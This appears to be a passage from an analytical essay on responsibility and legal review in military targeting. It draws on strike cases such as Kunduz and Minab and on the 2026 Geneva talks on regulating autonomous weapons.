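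During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the cell that matched aircraft to targets had planned to work twelve hours a day. When the pace of the war overwhelmed the cell, its staff switched to working around the clock, a small change that kept the process running. More seriously, a senior legal adviser recalled that, with hundreds of sorties a day, crews struck some dynamic targets without prior legal review, especially when troops needed air support.

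A diagram of the six phases would show a legal review in both cases, whether or not a lawyer had seen the target. A check can disappear in practice while it remains in the doctrine, and people later in the process may go on relying on it. Looking at what people actually did also makes responsibility easier to trace, because an investigator could ask who knew that reviews had stopped and who could have slowed the strikes. The study's main weakness is that Danielsson and Ljungkvist worked largely from "lessons learned" reports and other second-hand accounts, which may leave out many of the small decisions they want to find.

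People can share responsibility without each being less responsible. A force could name one officer to answer for the claim that the hall is still a workshop on the day of the attack, and another for the casualty estimate. That would have been useful at Minab, where the public still does not know who approved the school as a target.

### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

| Disagreement | What evidence could show | What would remain |
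|---|---|---|
| Can general rules replace a judgment about one attack? | How often the situation changes after people write the rules, and how often a description fits the wrong thing | Whether the law, or fairness to the people at risk, requires somebody to consider their case |
| How much must the last person know? | How many mistakes a last look prevents or causes | Whether anyone may release a weapon purely on trust |
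| Can each stage rely on the one before? | How often staff carry out each check, use fresh evidence and catch errors | How many errors are acceptable |

Of these disagreements, the one about relying on earlier stages is the most factual. Minab is evidence against relying on them, since several reviews apparently repeated an old label. Ekelhof gives another reason to expect trouble in long campaigns. In the Balkans, in Libya and at the start of the war against Islamic State, NATO members ran out of prepared targets within days or weeks and had less time to develop new ones. A command could examine the question by sampling approved targets and finding out who last looked at fresh evidence for each one, and when.

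The evidence about the last person in the cycle is more mixed. At Kunduz, the controller had supplied correct coordinates, but the gunship's crew identified the target building by sight and fired on the hospital. A satellite-guided bomb aimed at those coordinates would probably have hit the right compound. At Uruzgan, the helicopter crews stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing, but only after the first salvo.

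A last look may therefore help most if the crew can stop an attack but can't choose another target without approval. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 target folders describe the wrong building. If nobody looks, the force makes 10 wrongful strikes. If crews can only stop attacks, and they notice six of the errors, four wrongful strikes remain, though crews will sometimes spare a lawful target by mistake. If they can also switch to a building that seems to fit better, and do so wrongly in five of the other 990 cases, the total rises to nine.

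Figures like these can't determine what duty the last person has to the people below. Attackers must call off a strike once it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful, but a pilot above thick cloud can see very little of the target. A force could avoid the duty in practice by arranging for nobody to look. Under the NATO doctrine that Roorda quotes, wilful blindness is no excuse, so a force may not do this deliberately. It is less clear what the doctrine requires of a force that could have put a camera over the compound but decided to use it elsewhere.

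### The UN talks in 2026

Governments have argued about autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. Its member states met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to discuss the possible basis of an agreement on these weapons (Travers, 2026, *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*). Halfway through, the campaign Stop Killer Robots reported that 98 states wanted binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The conference ran over into Saturday, when countries agreed to open a path towards an agreement, although the United States and Russia were reluctant to accept a binding one (The New Indian Express, 2026, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*). The 128 parties could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding text (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

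A government could support a treaty whether or not it thinks judgment before launch is enough, because a binding text could require a person to approve each target or only to set limits on the area, time and kind of target. In March, several delegations wanted language on human judgment and control throughout a weapon's life. That language is closer to Ekelhof's view because it covers more than the moment of firing, but it is also compatible with the ICRC's position because it could require judgment at that moment.

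The negotiators' draft definition from November 2024, which Dorsey quotes, focuses on the later steps. It covers systems that can identify or select a target and engage it "without intervention by a human user in the execution of these tasks". The searching munition would fall under that definition however carefully staff had planned its flight. The definition would not cover the F-16's bomb, because people selected the compound. It also would not cover a program that only proposes targets, even if the officers who approved them looked at no other information.
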